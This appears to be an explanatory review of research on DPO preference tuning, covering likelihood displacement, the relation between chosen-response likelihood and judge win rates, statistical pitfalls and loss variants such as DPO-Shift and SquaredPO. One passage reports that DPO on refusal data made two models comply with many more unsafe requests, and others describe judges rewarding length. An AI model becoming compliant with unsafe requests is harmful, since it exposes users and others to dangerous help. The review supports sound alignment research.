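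The curve they fitted comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels and measured how the gold-standard score changed as a language model optimized for the second one. The formula for reinforcement learning is

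R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from fitting the data, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.04, the curve reaches a maximum of 0.18 at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to 0.08 at a divergence of 100. The formula gives zero when d is zero, so it describes improvement over a starting level more naturally than it describes a raw win rate.

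Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this formula did, so the data support a rise and fall but don't establish which equation is right.

**Chosen likelihood as a measure of distance.** Rafailov and colleagues also offer a reason to expect chosen likelihood to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before preference tuning starts. Those responses then resemble text that the reference model would write, so

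average of log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) ≈ −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Because KL divergence can't be negative, the average log-ratio must fall below zero as the tuned model moves away from the reference model, even if tuning is going well. This reasoning is less reliable when the chosen responses come from other models, as they do in UltraFeedback.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of this fall in likelihood, and again found that win rates rose and then declined. They conclude that some loss of chosen likelihood is not necessarily a problem, and may even be needed for improvement.

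The three papers may therefore describe a single pattern. Chosen likelihood, distance between weights and KL divergence all partly measure how far tuning has moved the model. If a moderate amount of tuning helps and too much does harm, win rate will peak at some middle value of any statistic that changes steadily during training, whether or not that statistic causes the peak.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

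Some later papers changed the training loss to keep chosen responses more likely, which allows a more direct test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number f. Ordinary DPO has f = 1, and smaller values lead to a higher chosen likelihood. They tuned two models on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o scored the results on MT-Bench:

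| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (highest chosen likelihood) | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

For both models, the setting with the highest chosen likelihood had the lowest score. Llama did best with f at 0.8 or 0.9, which fits the idea that a middling likelihood is best. For Qwen, however, no fixed value of f beat ordinary DPO. Llama's score dropped by 0.3 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95 and then partly recovered, so differences of this size may be noise.

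Even a large change in likelihood can have little effect on quality. With f = 0.95, the chosen responses in the test data had a perplexity of 4.5 (an average log-probability of −1.50 per token), compared with 19.0 (−2.94) for ordinary DPO. Yet Llama scored slightly lower on MT-Bench at this setting than with ordinary DPO, and Qwen scored the same.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) gives a reason to keep the likelihood of chosen responses from falling in longer training runs. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained with its modified loss beat DPO models by a statistically significant margin after two or more passes through the data. This is compatible with the 2024 results. If some drop in likelihood accompanies useful tuning and a large drop accompanies too much tuning, then limiting the drop should help most when training runs too long.

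Researchers still treat falling likelihood as a problem. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call likelihood displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO, but also describe the likelihood margin as only a proxy for what developers want.

### What a better quadratic fit shows

A quadratic always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero. Any improvement is therefore best compared with what chance would produce. With n independent points, adding an irrelevant term reduces the squared error by a fraction of about 1/(n − 2) on average. This would lower the root mean square error by only about 0.5% for 97 points and 1% for 49.

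The improvements of 24% and 26% reported by Shi and colleagues are far larger. They would be significant at the 5% level in a standard F-test even if the data were equivalent to only 11 independent points, so the curvature is probably real.

However, a curve can bend without ever turning downwards. Suppose win rate W depends on chosen likelihood L as follows:

W = 0.60 − 0.04 · (L + 0.5)²

As log-likelihood L rises from −3 to −2 to −1, win probability W rises from 0.35 to 0.51 to 0.59. A quadratic fits these data much better than a line, but its peak is at L = −0.5, beyond the observed range, so W rises with L throughout the data. To show that too much likelihood does harm, a researcher has to establish that the peak lies inside the range of the data. They can do this by fitting separate lines to the points on either side of the supposed peak and checking that the first rises and the second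 falls.

In the maps of individual checkpoints, the best result falls in the middle of the likelihood range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best result from 18 runs of 39 checkpoints each is partly luck. Even if likelihood had no effect on quality, the luckiest checkpoint would probably fall at the likelihoods where checkpoints are most common. Retesting the best checkpoint on new prompts, alongside some with higher and lower likelihoods, would test whether its lead is real.

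### Checkpoints from the same run

Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they don't provide separate pieces of evidence. When two measurements change smoothly over time, this approximation gives the number of independent points that would be equally informative about their correlation:

effective number = n · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between each likelihood and the next one in the run, and ρ₂ is the corresponding correlation for win rates. If both are 0.9, 39 checkpoints count as about 4 independent points. A significance test that treats them as 39 independent points will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

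The formula also holds only if neither measurement has a steady trend, but likelihoods usually have one during preference tuning. Any two quantities that move steadily during training will be correlated. For example, a run's chosen likelihood would correlate with the total electricity the run has used so far, but that wouldn't show that one controls the other.

A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing changes between checkpoints. If likelihood tracks quality, an unusually large fall in likelihood between two checkpoints should coincide with an unusual change in win rate over the same interval. This requires precise win rates, because the change between neighbouring checkpoints is often smaller than the sampling error. Training more runs and counting each run once is usually better.

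The 97 points for the 7B model come from 18 runs, about five per run. All the runs use the same starting model, evaluation prompts and judge. An oddity in any of these could affect every run in the same way, and adding checkpoints would not reveal it.

### Pooling different runs

Putting several runs into one plot can reverse the direction of a correlation. Suppose two runs, A and B, have three checkpoints each:

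| Checkpoint | Chosen likelihood | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, early | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| A, middle | −1.2 | 0.55 |
| A, late | −1.4 | 0.60 |
| B, early | −2.0 | 0.30 |
| B, middle | −2.2 | 0.35 |
| B, late | −2.4 | 0.40 |

Within each run, the win rate rises as likelihood falls, with a correlation of −1. Over all six checkpoints, however, the correlation is +0.76. Run B has lower likelihoods and lower win rates than run A, perhaps because its learning rate was too high, and this difference outweighs the trend within each run. Subtracting each run's averages from its likelihoods and win rates removes the difference and returns the correlation to −1.

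Both correlations are correct, but one is between the two runs and the other is within each run. A developer would do well to pick the run with the higher likelihood, but would do badly to pick a checkpoint that way, because within each run the checkpoint with the highest likelihood has the lowest win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with reward accuracy and found little or no correlation for DPO and the hinge loss. The correlation for IPO was weak and positive, but it came entirely from differences in model size. Larger models fitted the preference data better and also wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. The training loss was a similarly poor guide to win rate.

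The main plot by Shi and colleagues combines runs from three losses, with several settings for each, so pooling could affect it too. If one loss tended to produce low likelihoods and poor responses, and another produced high likelihoods and mediocre responses, the combined plot could have a peak that no single run has. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because their learning curves show declines within individual DPO and IPO runs. Fitting each loss separately, with its own starting level for each run, would show how much of the curve comes from differences between runs.

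### How judge noise weakens a correlation

Random error in a win rate makes any relationship with likelihood look weaker than it is. If the likelihoods are exact,

observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of the win rate)

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured win rates that comes from real differences between checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8 with likelihood. Near 50%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.4 points with 433 prompts and 5 points with 100.

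| Judge | Prompts | Real spread in the judge's win rates | Sampling error | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 433 | 3.0 points | 2.4 points | 0.62 |
| Right 80% of the time | 433 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.48 |
| Always right | 100 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points | 0.41 |
| Right 80% of the time | 100 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 0.27 |

A judge that is right 80% of the time on both wins and losses shrinks real differences in win rate to 60% of their size, while sampling error stays the same.

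The table assumes sampling errors are independent. If all checkpoints answer the same prompts, their errors partly cancel and the observed correlation is closer to the true one.

A weak correlation is poor evidence that likelihood and quality are unrelated, particularly if the checkpoints are similar or the prompts are few. A researcher can estimate the win rate's reliability by splitting the prompts into two random halves and correlating the checkpoints' win rates on one half with their win rates on the other. If the checkpoints rank differently in the two halves, the win rate is too noisy to test its relationship with anything else.

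### How judge bias can create a correlation

Judge bias can produce a correlation when quality doesn't change at all. Suppose that five checkpoints all write equally good responses, but average length grows from 150 to 250 words during training, and the judge adds one percentage point to the win rate for every 10 extra words:

| Response length | Chosen likelihood | True win rate | Measured win rate |
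|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | −0.9 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 175 words | −1.0 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 200 words | −1.1 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 225 words | −1.2 | 50% | 57.5% |
| 250 words | −1.3 | 50% | 60.0% |

The correlation between chosen likelihood and the measured win rate is −1, from which someone could wrongly conclude that lower likelihood improves the model. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explained their own results by training the 2.8B model with a length penalty. The win rate still rose and then fell, so growing length was not the only cause.

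Bias can also favour high likelihood. As well as using MT-Bench, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare their models' answers directly with those of ordinary DPO. They showed the judge a reference answer from the dataset and told it to consider which response was closer in meaning. Models with f close to 1 consistently beat DPO in this test.

A model with a higher chosen likelihood tends to write answers more like the chosen ones, so these instructions favour it directly. They suit the stated aim of measuring how well each model matches the chosen responses. But the resulting win rate is weak evidence that users would prefer the answers, and any correlation between it and likelihood would be partly due to the test's design. The MT-Bench results, which showed a less consistent advantage, are better evidence of general quality.

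A judge's preference for familiar wording could have a similar effect. Human labels on outputs from both high- and low-likelihood checkpoints help detect such problems by showing whether the judge's errors change with likelihood.

### Designing a better study

A stronger study would change likelihood deliberately, repeat every setting, and count each training run as one observation. For example, a researcher could keep β fixed and try four weights on the extra likelihood loss, including zero, with five random seeds each, for a total of 20 runs. Choosing the number of training steps in advance would avoid the bias from picking each run's best checkpoint.

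If win rates from the same setting vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two settings has a 95% margin of about ±2.9 points. Testing only for a correlation across all 20 runs would be less sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.6. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with the same chance would require about 47 runs. Small open models keep the cost down, although the results of Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the size of the decline depends on model size.

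The prompts should come from the same held-out preference pairs that supply the likelihoods, so that a difference in prompts can't explain any divergence. A second set of unrelated prompts would show whether the result holds for new requests. Sampling some responses at temperature 1, without top-p, would show whether the decoding settings hide or exaggerate changes in the model.

Two judge models from different families should compare each setting's outputs with the reference model's, and the outputs of the settings with the highest and lowest likelihoods with each other. They should see the two outputs in each pair in random or balanced order. People should also label a random sample of pairs from every setting.

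The added loss will probably change KL divergence as well as likelihood. To separate the two, the researcher could also compare runs at checkpoints with equal KL divergence. If win rate still varies with chosen likelihood, then likelihood provides information that KL divergence doesn't. If it doesn't vary, KL divergence may explain the pattern just as well. It is worth comparing runs at equal response length for the same reason.

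The researcher should write down the main judge, the opponent and the expected shape of the relationship before seeing the results. If the hypothesis is that win rate is highest at a middling likelihood, the researcher can find the peak on half of the prompts, then use the other half, preferably with newly trained runs, to test whether the win rate falls on both sides of it. To compare a curve with a line, the researcher can leave out one whole run, fit both to the remaining runs, predict the omitted run's win rate, and repeat this for every run. A curve that only follows noise will lose its advantage over the line in this test.

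Confidence intervals should come from resampling both runs and prompts. Publishing the likelihood, win rate, response length and KL divergence of every checkpoint, labelled by run, would let readers calculate the relationship between likelihood and win rate within and between runs.

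## Explaining why likelihood and win rate diverge

Suppose a preference dataset contains two responses to a prompt, and training changes the model's probabilities as follows:

| Response | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Rejected | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| All others | 0.400 | 0.899 |

With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489 because the rejected response has become 300 times less likely and the chosen one only 3 times less likely. The model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but it writes another response 90% of the time.

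The win rate therefore depends mainly on the other responses. Suppose the chosen response beats the opponent's answer 70% of the time and the rejected one beats it 30% of the time. If the other responses win 60% of the time on average, the win rate rises from 54% to 61%. If they win 30% of the time, it falls from 42% to 34%. The loss and both likelihoods are the same in the two cases, so a training log doesn't show whether the win rate rose or fell.

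The loss would also be 0.489 if the chosen response rose to 0.594, the rejected one fell to 0.006 and the others stayed at 0.4. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model minimises the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor gives another model that minimises it, however the new model spreads the remaining probability.

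### How training lowers the chosen response's likelihood

The chosen response's likelihood can fall even though the DPO loss rewards raising it, partly because lowering the rejected response's likelihood is often the easier way to reduce the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the logarithm becomes very steep near zero. At the end of the example, halving the rejected response's probability lowers it by only 0.0005, yet this widens the margin as much as doubling the chosen response's probability, which would raise it by 0.1.

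This explains why the likelihood of the rejected response falls so far. The likelihood of the chosen response falls too because the same weights produce both responses, which usually have much in common. Yang and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses say, in almost the same words, that Dan got a coke out of the cooler. An update that makes one sentence less likely tends to make the other less likely too. They checked this on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B by comparing the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each response more likely. The two directions had a positive inner product, meaning that they broadly agreed, for 71.4% of the test pairs.

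Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain the mechanism in more detail in *Unintentional Unalignment*. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. The better the two lists match, the more probable the token. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Every token whose list points in that direction becomes more probable, including tokens that appear in neither response.

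In a simplified version, each list has one number, which measures how negative the token's meaning is. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding by 1 − 2 = −1, away from negative meanings. One step of that size gives:

| Token | Negativity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

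"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". The same thing happens in real models, although their lists contain thousands of numbers and training changes the tokens' lists too.

A fall in the average chosen likelihood may also come from a few tokens in each response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens. If five tokens in a 200-token response each lose 4 units of log-probability, the per-token average falls by 0.1 even if the other 195 are as likely as before.

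### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They tested this with prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. After fine-tuning each model on the chosen responses, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses, and repeated the DPO run for ten prompts. For each model, the table shows the largest fall in the chosen response's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

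| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

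The size of a fall in the likelihood of the chosen response is a poor guide to its effect on quality. The largest fall, in which Llama's log-probability for "Yes" dropped from −0.01 to −3.5, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or an extra space, which should make no difference to a judge. Gemma's fall was much smaller but partly harmful.

These experiments also show that displacement does not require conflicts between many training pairs, long responses or the initial fine-tuning, all of which other researchers had blamed for it. It occurred with a single prompt and one-token responses, and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. But training repeatedly on one prompt is an extreme set-up, so we can infer little from these experiments about how common harmful displacement is in ordinary training.

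In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already tuned to follow instructions, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each of a set of prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. For those pairs, a reward model picked the better response.

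DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Training had lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the probability had shifted to answers that complied.

A win rate on everyday requests would probably miss this failure, since few of those requests are unsafe. A judge that scored only helpfulness might even prefer the compliant answers. To catch the problem, a developer has to measure refusals separately.

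For ordinary instruction-following, however, Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement may often be benign, because DPO has often improved general-purpose models. The results from Yang and colleagues support this. DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama 3 8B and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen 2 7B, even though it made chosen responses less likely on average. This fits the argument by Rafailov and colleagues that some fall in chosen likelihood comes with useful tuning.

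Too much displacement makes a model's output unusable. When Yang and colleagues gave the rejected response slightly more weight than DPO does, multiplying its log-ratio by 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

### Finding the pairs that cause it

If similar pairs cause displacement, a developer could look for them before training. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

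CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the dot is an inner product. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which is not true of a real network, so the score needed testing. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset. For all three models they tested, the higher a subset's score, the worse the change in the likelihood of chosen responses. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

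The score depends partly on response length. If every token had the same hidden embedding, with norm 1, a chosen response of n⁺ tokens and a rejected one of n⁻ tokens would have a score of n⁺(n⁻ − n⁺), which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so high-scoring pairs often have long rejected responses. Selecting pairs by the raw score could therefore train the model to write longer answers, which would raise its win rate under a judge that favours length.

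In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. A developer would therefore have to discard at least 85% of the data, which is easier to accept for a narrow goal such as refusal than for general tuning.

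### Rankings that DPO rarely reverses

Displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen response. Chen and colleagues studied a separate problem, in which the model still ranks the rejected response higher. Either problem can occur without the other. In the first example of this section, the chosen response's probability fell but the ranking was right. If training instead raised the chosen response's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowered the rejected one's from 0.4 to 0.3, there would be no displacement, but the ranking would still be wrong.

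Under their theorem, introduced earlier, the tuned model ranks a pair correctly when its loss on that pair is below −log σ(βc), where c measures how strongly the reference model favoured the rejected response. At this threshold, the tuned model assigns the two responses equal probability, so its own log-ratio is zero and only c remains in the loss.

The same calculation shows why large errors are so hard to correct. The strength with which a pair pulls on the model's weights is proportional to σ(−βm), where m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss. It starts at σ(0) = 0.5 and shrinks as the pair's loss improves. At the moment of reversal, it is σ(−βc):

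| Reference model's error (c) | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Pull at the moment of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

These figures use β = 0.1. A pair with an error of 50 has lost almost all its influence by the time its ranking changes. Errors this large are not unusual for long responses, because log-likelihoods add up over hundreds of tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn had much longer responses than the easy ones.

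In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, each trained with three random seeds, most of the pairs that a tuned model ranked correctly were ones its reference model had already ranked correctly. In one Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting.

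Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge partly because a model can improve its own writing while most of the wrong rankings in the dataset stay wrong. Reversing those rankings takes long training or a weaker tie to the reference model, and both move the model further from where it started. Chen and colleagues speculate that this damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, which would lower the win rate while ranking accuracy rises. They did not test this directly.

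### The effect of which responses are in the data

Kim and colleagues examined how a single DPO update changes the probability of each response. They compared the response's actual win rate against the responses it is paired with to the win rate implied by the model's current DPO rewards. If the actual rate is higher, the update raises the response's probability, and if it is lower, the update reduces it. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons will therefore lose probability if the model's rewards imply a 70% win rate. This drop corrects the model's overestimate of the response. Responses that never appear in the data receive no direct update.

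In most datasets, however, a chosen response appears in only one pair, so its recorded win rate is 100%. The model's implied win rate is always lower, so the rule predicts that the likelihood of every chosen response will rise. But the rule ignores how training on one response affects the likelihood of others, so the falls that researchers observe must come from those effects.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. After one update on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the likelihood of an unrelated response hardly changed. After one update on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, apparently because updates for some pairs affected responses in others. Razin and colleagues show that connections between tokens can make a chosen response less likely even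 with a single pair.

If DPO gives no direct guidance on responses outside its training data, improving the responses in that data should help. Kim and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They first ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Then they generated several new responses to each prompt with the reference model, replaced the chosen response with the one a reward model scored highest, and ran DPO again. In a further round, they used the newly tuned model both to generate the candidates and as the starting point for training.

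The first improved model had a win rate of 52.7% against ordinary DPO. The second had 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. The 58.6% result is the most convincing. Distinguishing a 2.1-point lead from chance would take about 2,200 prompts. Under Bradley–Terry, the two smaller leads imply that the second model would beat ordinary DPO only 54.8% of the time, so either the estimates are noisy or the judge's preferences do not fit a single scale. The experiment changed both the quality of the responses and who wrote them, so it doesn't show which mattered.

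### The case for win rate as the objective

So far, win rate has served as the standard against which to check likelihood. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) defend that choice in *Preference learning made easy*. They ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone, and they set two conditions:

- **Preference consistency.** If there is only one prompt, one possible response and one opposing response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response.
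- **Prevalence consistency.** Prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses must count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model writes like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's.

They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions:

score = average of h( P(the model's response beats the opponent's) )

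Here h is any strictly increasing function, and the average is over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. Prevalence consistency lets us break any score down into single comparisons, and preference consistency then determines the score of each comparison. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary mean win probability.

Ranking accuracy fails the second condition. It measures only the chosen and rejected responses, which make up 10% of what the tuned model writes in the example at the start of this section. Chosen likelihood fails for a similar reason, because the dataset determines which responses it measures.

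The theorem assumes that win rate reflects people's true preferences, so it doesn't justify relying on a win rate from a biased judge. The evaluator also still has to choose the prompts and the opponent. The theorem implies that measuring factual accuracy or safety requires information beyond the preference data, not that these qualities are unimportant.

Prevalence consistency is the more debatable condition. It requires a rare response to count only in proportion to its frequency, so a model that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand answers loses at most 0.1 percentage points of win rate. Someone who considers such an answer a thousand times worse than a dull one would reject this condition or need a separate safety test.

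The theorem supports a family of win rates that differ in the choice of h, and that choice can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model A has a win probability of 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.20 on the other half, while model B has 0.60 on all of them. B is slightly ahead by mean win probability, 0.600 to 0.595. If h is the log-odds, which under Bradley–Terry amounts to comparing average rewards, A is well ahead, 1.60 to 0.41.

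Zhang and Ranganath show that reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises this kind of win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback does the same while training the model against an opponent that is also improving.

A lower DPO loss can come with a lower win rate, as when the win rate fell from 42% to 34%. Generating new responses throughout training would not fully solve this. The loss would then cover the right responses, but its value for each pair would still depend on the model's own probabilities as well as on which response people prefer.

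Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses is the purest way of raising their likelihood, and Zhang and Ranganath calculate how much it can achieve. If the model being tuned wrote both responses in each pair, then perfect fine-tuning gives it a win rate against its old self of

0.5 + 2 · (variance of the responses' average win probabilities)

with the variance taken over the model's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose the model writes good and bad answers equally often, a good one always beats a bad one, and two of the same kind tie. Good answers then win 75% of the time on average and bad ones 25%, so the variance is 0.0625 and the win rate after fine-tuning is 62.5%. A model that wrote only good answers would reach 75%. Fine-tuning falls short because it imitates the chosen responses, and a quarter of those are bad answers that were paired with other bad answers.

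Optimising win rate directly is harder in practice than the theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, using one judge model both to label the training pairs and to measure the final win rates. With a learned reward model, reinforcement learning reached win rates of 55% to 70% against the starting model, depending on β. Replacing the reward model with the judge's own preferences gave win rates of only 42% to 55%, although it should have raised them. Across all the versions they tried, how well each version minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of h, β or reward model did. They recommend running several seeds and choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

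In a recent comparison, a method closer to win rate optimisation did better than DPO, but the result depended on the opponent. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tested Direct Nash Optimization, which trains in repeated rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge. After three rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for DPO. Against an older version of GPT-4, however, DPO's win rate was 66.4%, higher than the 61.4% and 64.9% of the models from the first two rounds. GPT-4o was also the teacher, which may account for part of the gain.

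### Methods that keep chosen responses likely

If displacement were the main reason for poor win rates, preventing it should raise them. Researchers have tried several changes to the DPO loss:

- **An added likelihood loss** left the win probability unchanged or lowered it in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Cho and colleagues explain how it can take over. With common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), the added term pulls on the chosen response 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start of training, and the ratio grows as DPO's own pull fades.
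- **DPO-Positive** adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.
- **Bounded-DPO**, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities. Pushing the rejected response towards zero then brings little benefit. With an equal mixture, the change in the first example would raise the loss from 0.693 to 0.714 instead of lowering it.
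- **DPO-Shift**, from Yang and colleagues, gives the rejected response less weight. Some versions change the weight gradually during training.
- **SquaredPO** replaces the KL divergence on which DPO rests with another measure of distance from the reference model.

SquaredPO comes from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, which also offers an explanation of displacement. An f-divergence measures distance by applying a function f to the ratio t of a response's new probability to its old one, then averaging over responses. KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t. The paper proves that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. But t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, so the penalty is smallest when those responses have lost almost two-thirds of their probability.

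Under this narrower penalty, the best solution leaves every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at or below 37% of its old probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability hasn't changed. The paper proves that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

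The main results are as follows, with the best version of DPO-Shift for each model:

| Method and model | Test | DPO | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added likelihood loss, Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| DPO-Positive, Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Bounded-DPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| DPO-Shift, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench, scored by GPT-4o | 6.51 | 6.74 |
| DPO-Shift, Qwen 2 7B | MT-Bench, scored by GPT-4o | 6.88 | 7.04 |
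| SquaredPO, Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| SquaredPO, one pass through the data | Win rate over the untuned model, judged by GPT-4 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| SquaredPO, two passes | Same | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| SquaredPO, four passes | Same | 34.7% | 51.0% |

IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, so its results are free of judge bias, but it does not measure which response people would prefer. It has 541 prompts, and Cho and colleagues ran each method once, so gains of one or two points could easily be chance. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.5% with DPO, 26.9% with the added likelihood loss and 30.0% with Bounded-DPO. The added loss raised the likelihood of the chosen responses the most in their training runs, so raising that likelihood is evidently not enough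 by itself to improve scores.

The DPO-Shift figures are for the best of 16 versions of each model, so they overstate how well a typical version does. Seven of the 16 Llama versions beat DPO, as did three of the 16 Qwen versions. Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage in direct comparisons, but the judge's instructions favoured models that write like the chosen responses, as explained earlier.

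*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its method, MixDPO, had higher win rates than both DPO-Positive and the added likelihood loss after training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. MixDPO orders the training pairs by difficulty and keeps those that other researchers discard for causing displacement. The result suggests that these pairs can be useful if training handles them differently.

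The SquaredPO results are the clearest evidence that displacement accompanies harm. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and tested it on 512 posts. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, and the win rate against the untuned model dropped to 34.7%. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% of such responses did so, and the win rate held steady.

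However, SquaredPO only prevented a decline. Its win rate stayed at about 51%, never clearly better than the untuned model. DPO after one pass did at least as well as SquaredPO after four, so stopping DPO early would have avoided the same harm with a quarter of the training. The experiment also used only one model, one dataset and settings chosen for DPO. It doesn't show whether the falling likelihood caused the lower win rate or whether both resulted from moving too far from the reference model.

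## Using diversity statistics to decide when to stop training

In the SquaredPO experiment, stopping DPO after one pass through the data would have avoided the later fall in win rate. A developer can look for when to stop by measuring win rate throughout training, but each measurement requires generating new responses and having a judge compare them. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that are easier to measure, both calculated from the model's ten most likely next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, the sign is that top-k entropy starts to fall after rising. In hinge-loss runs, the sign is that top-k mass shrinks.

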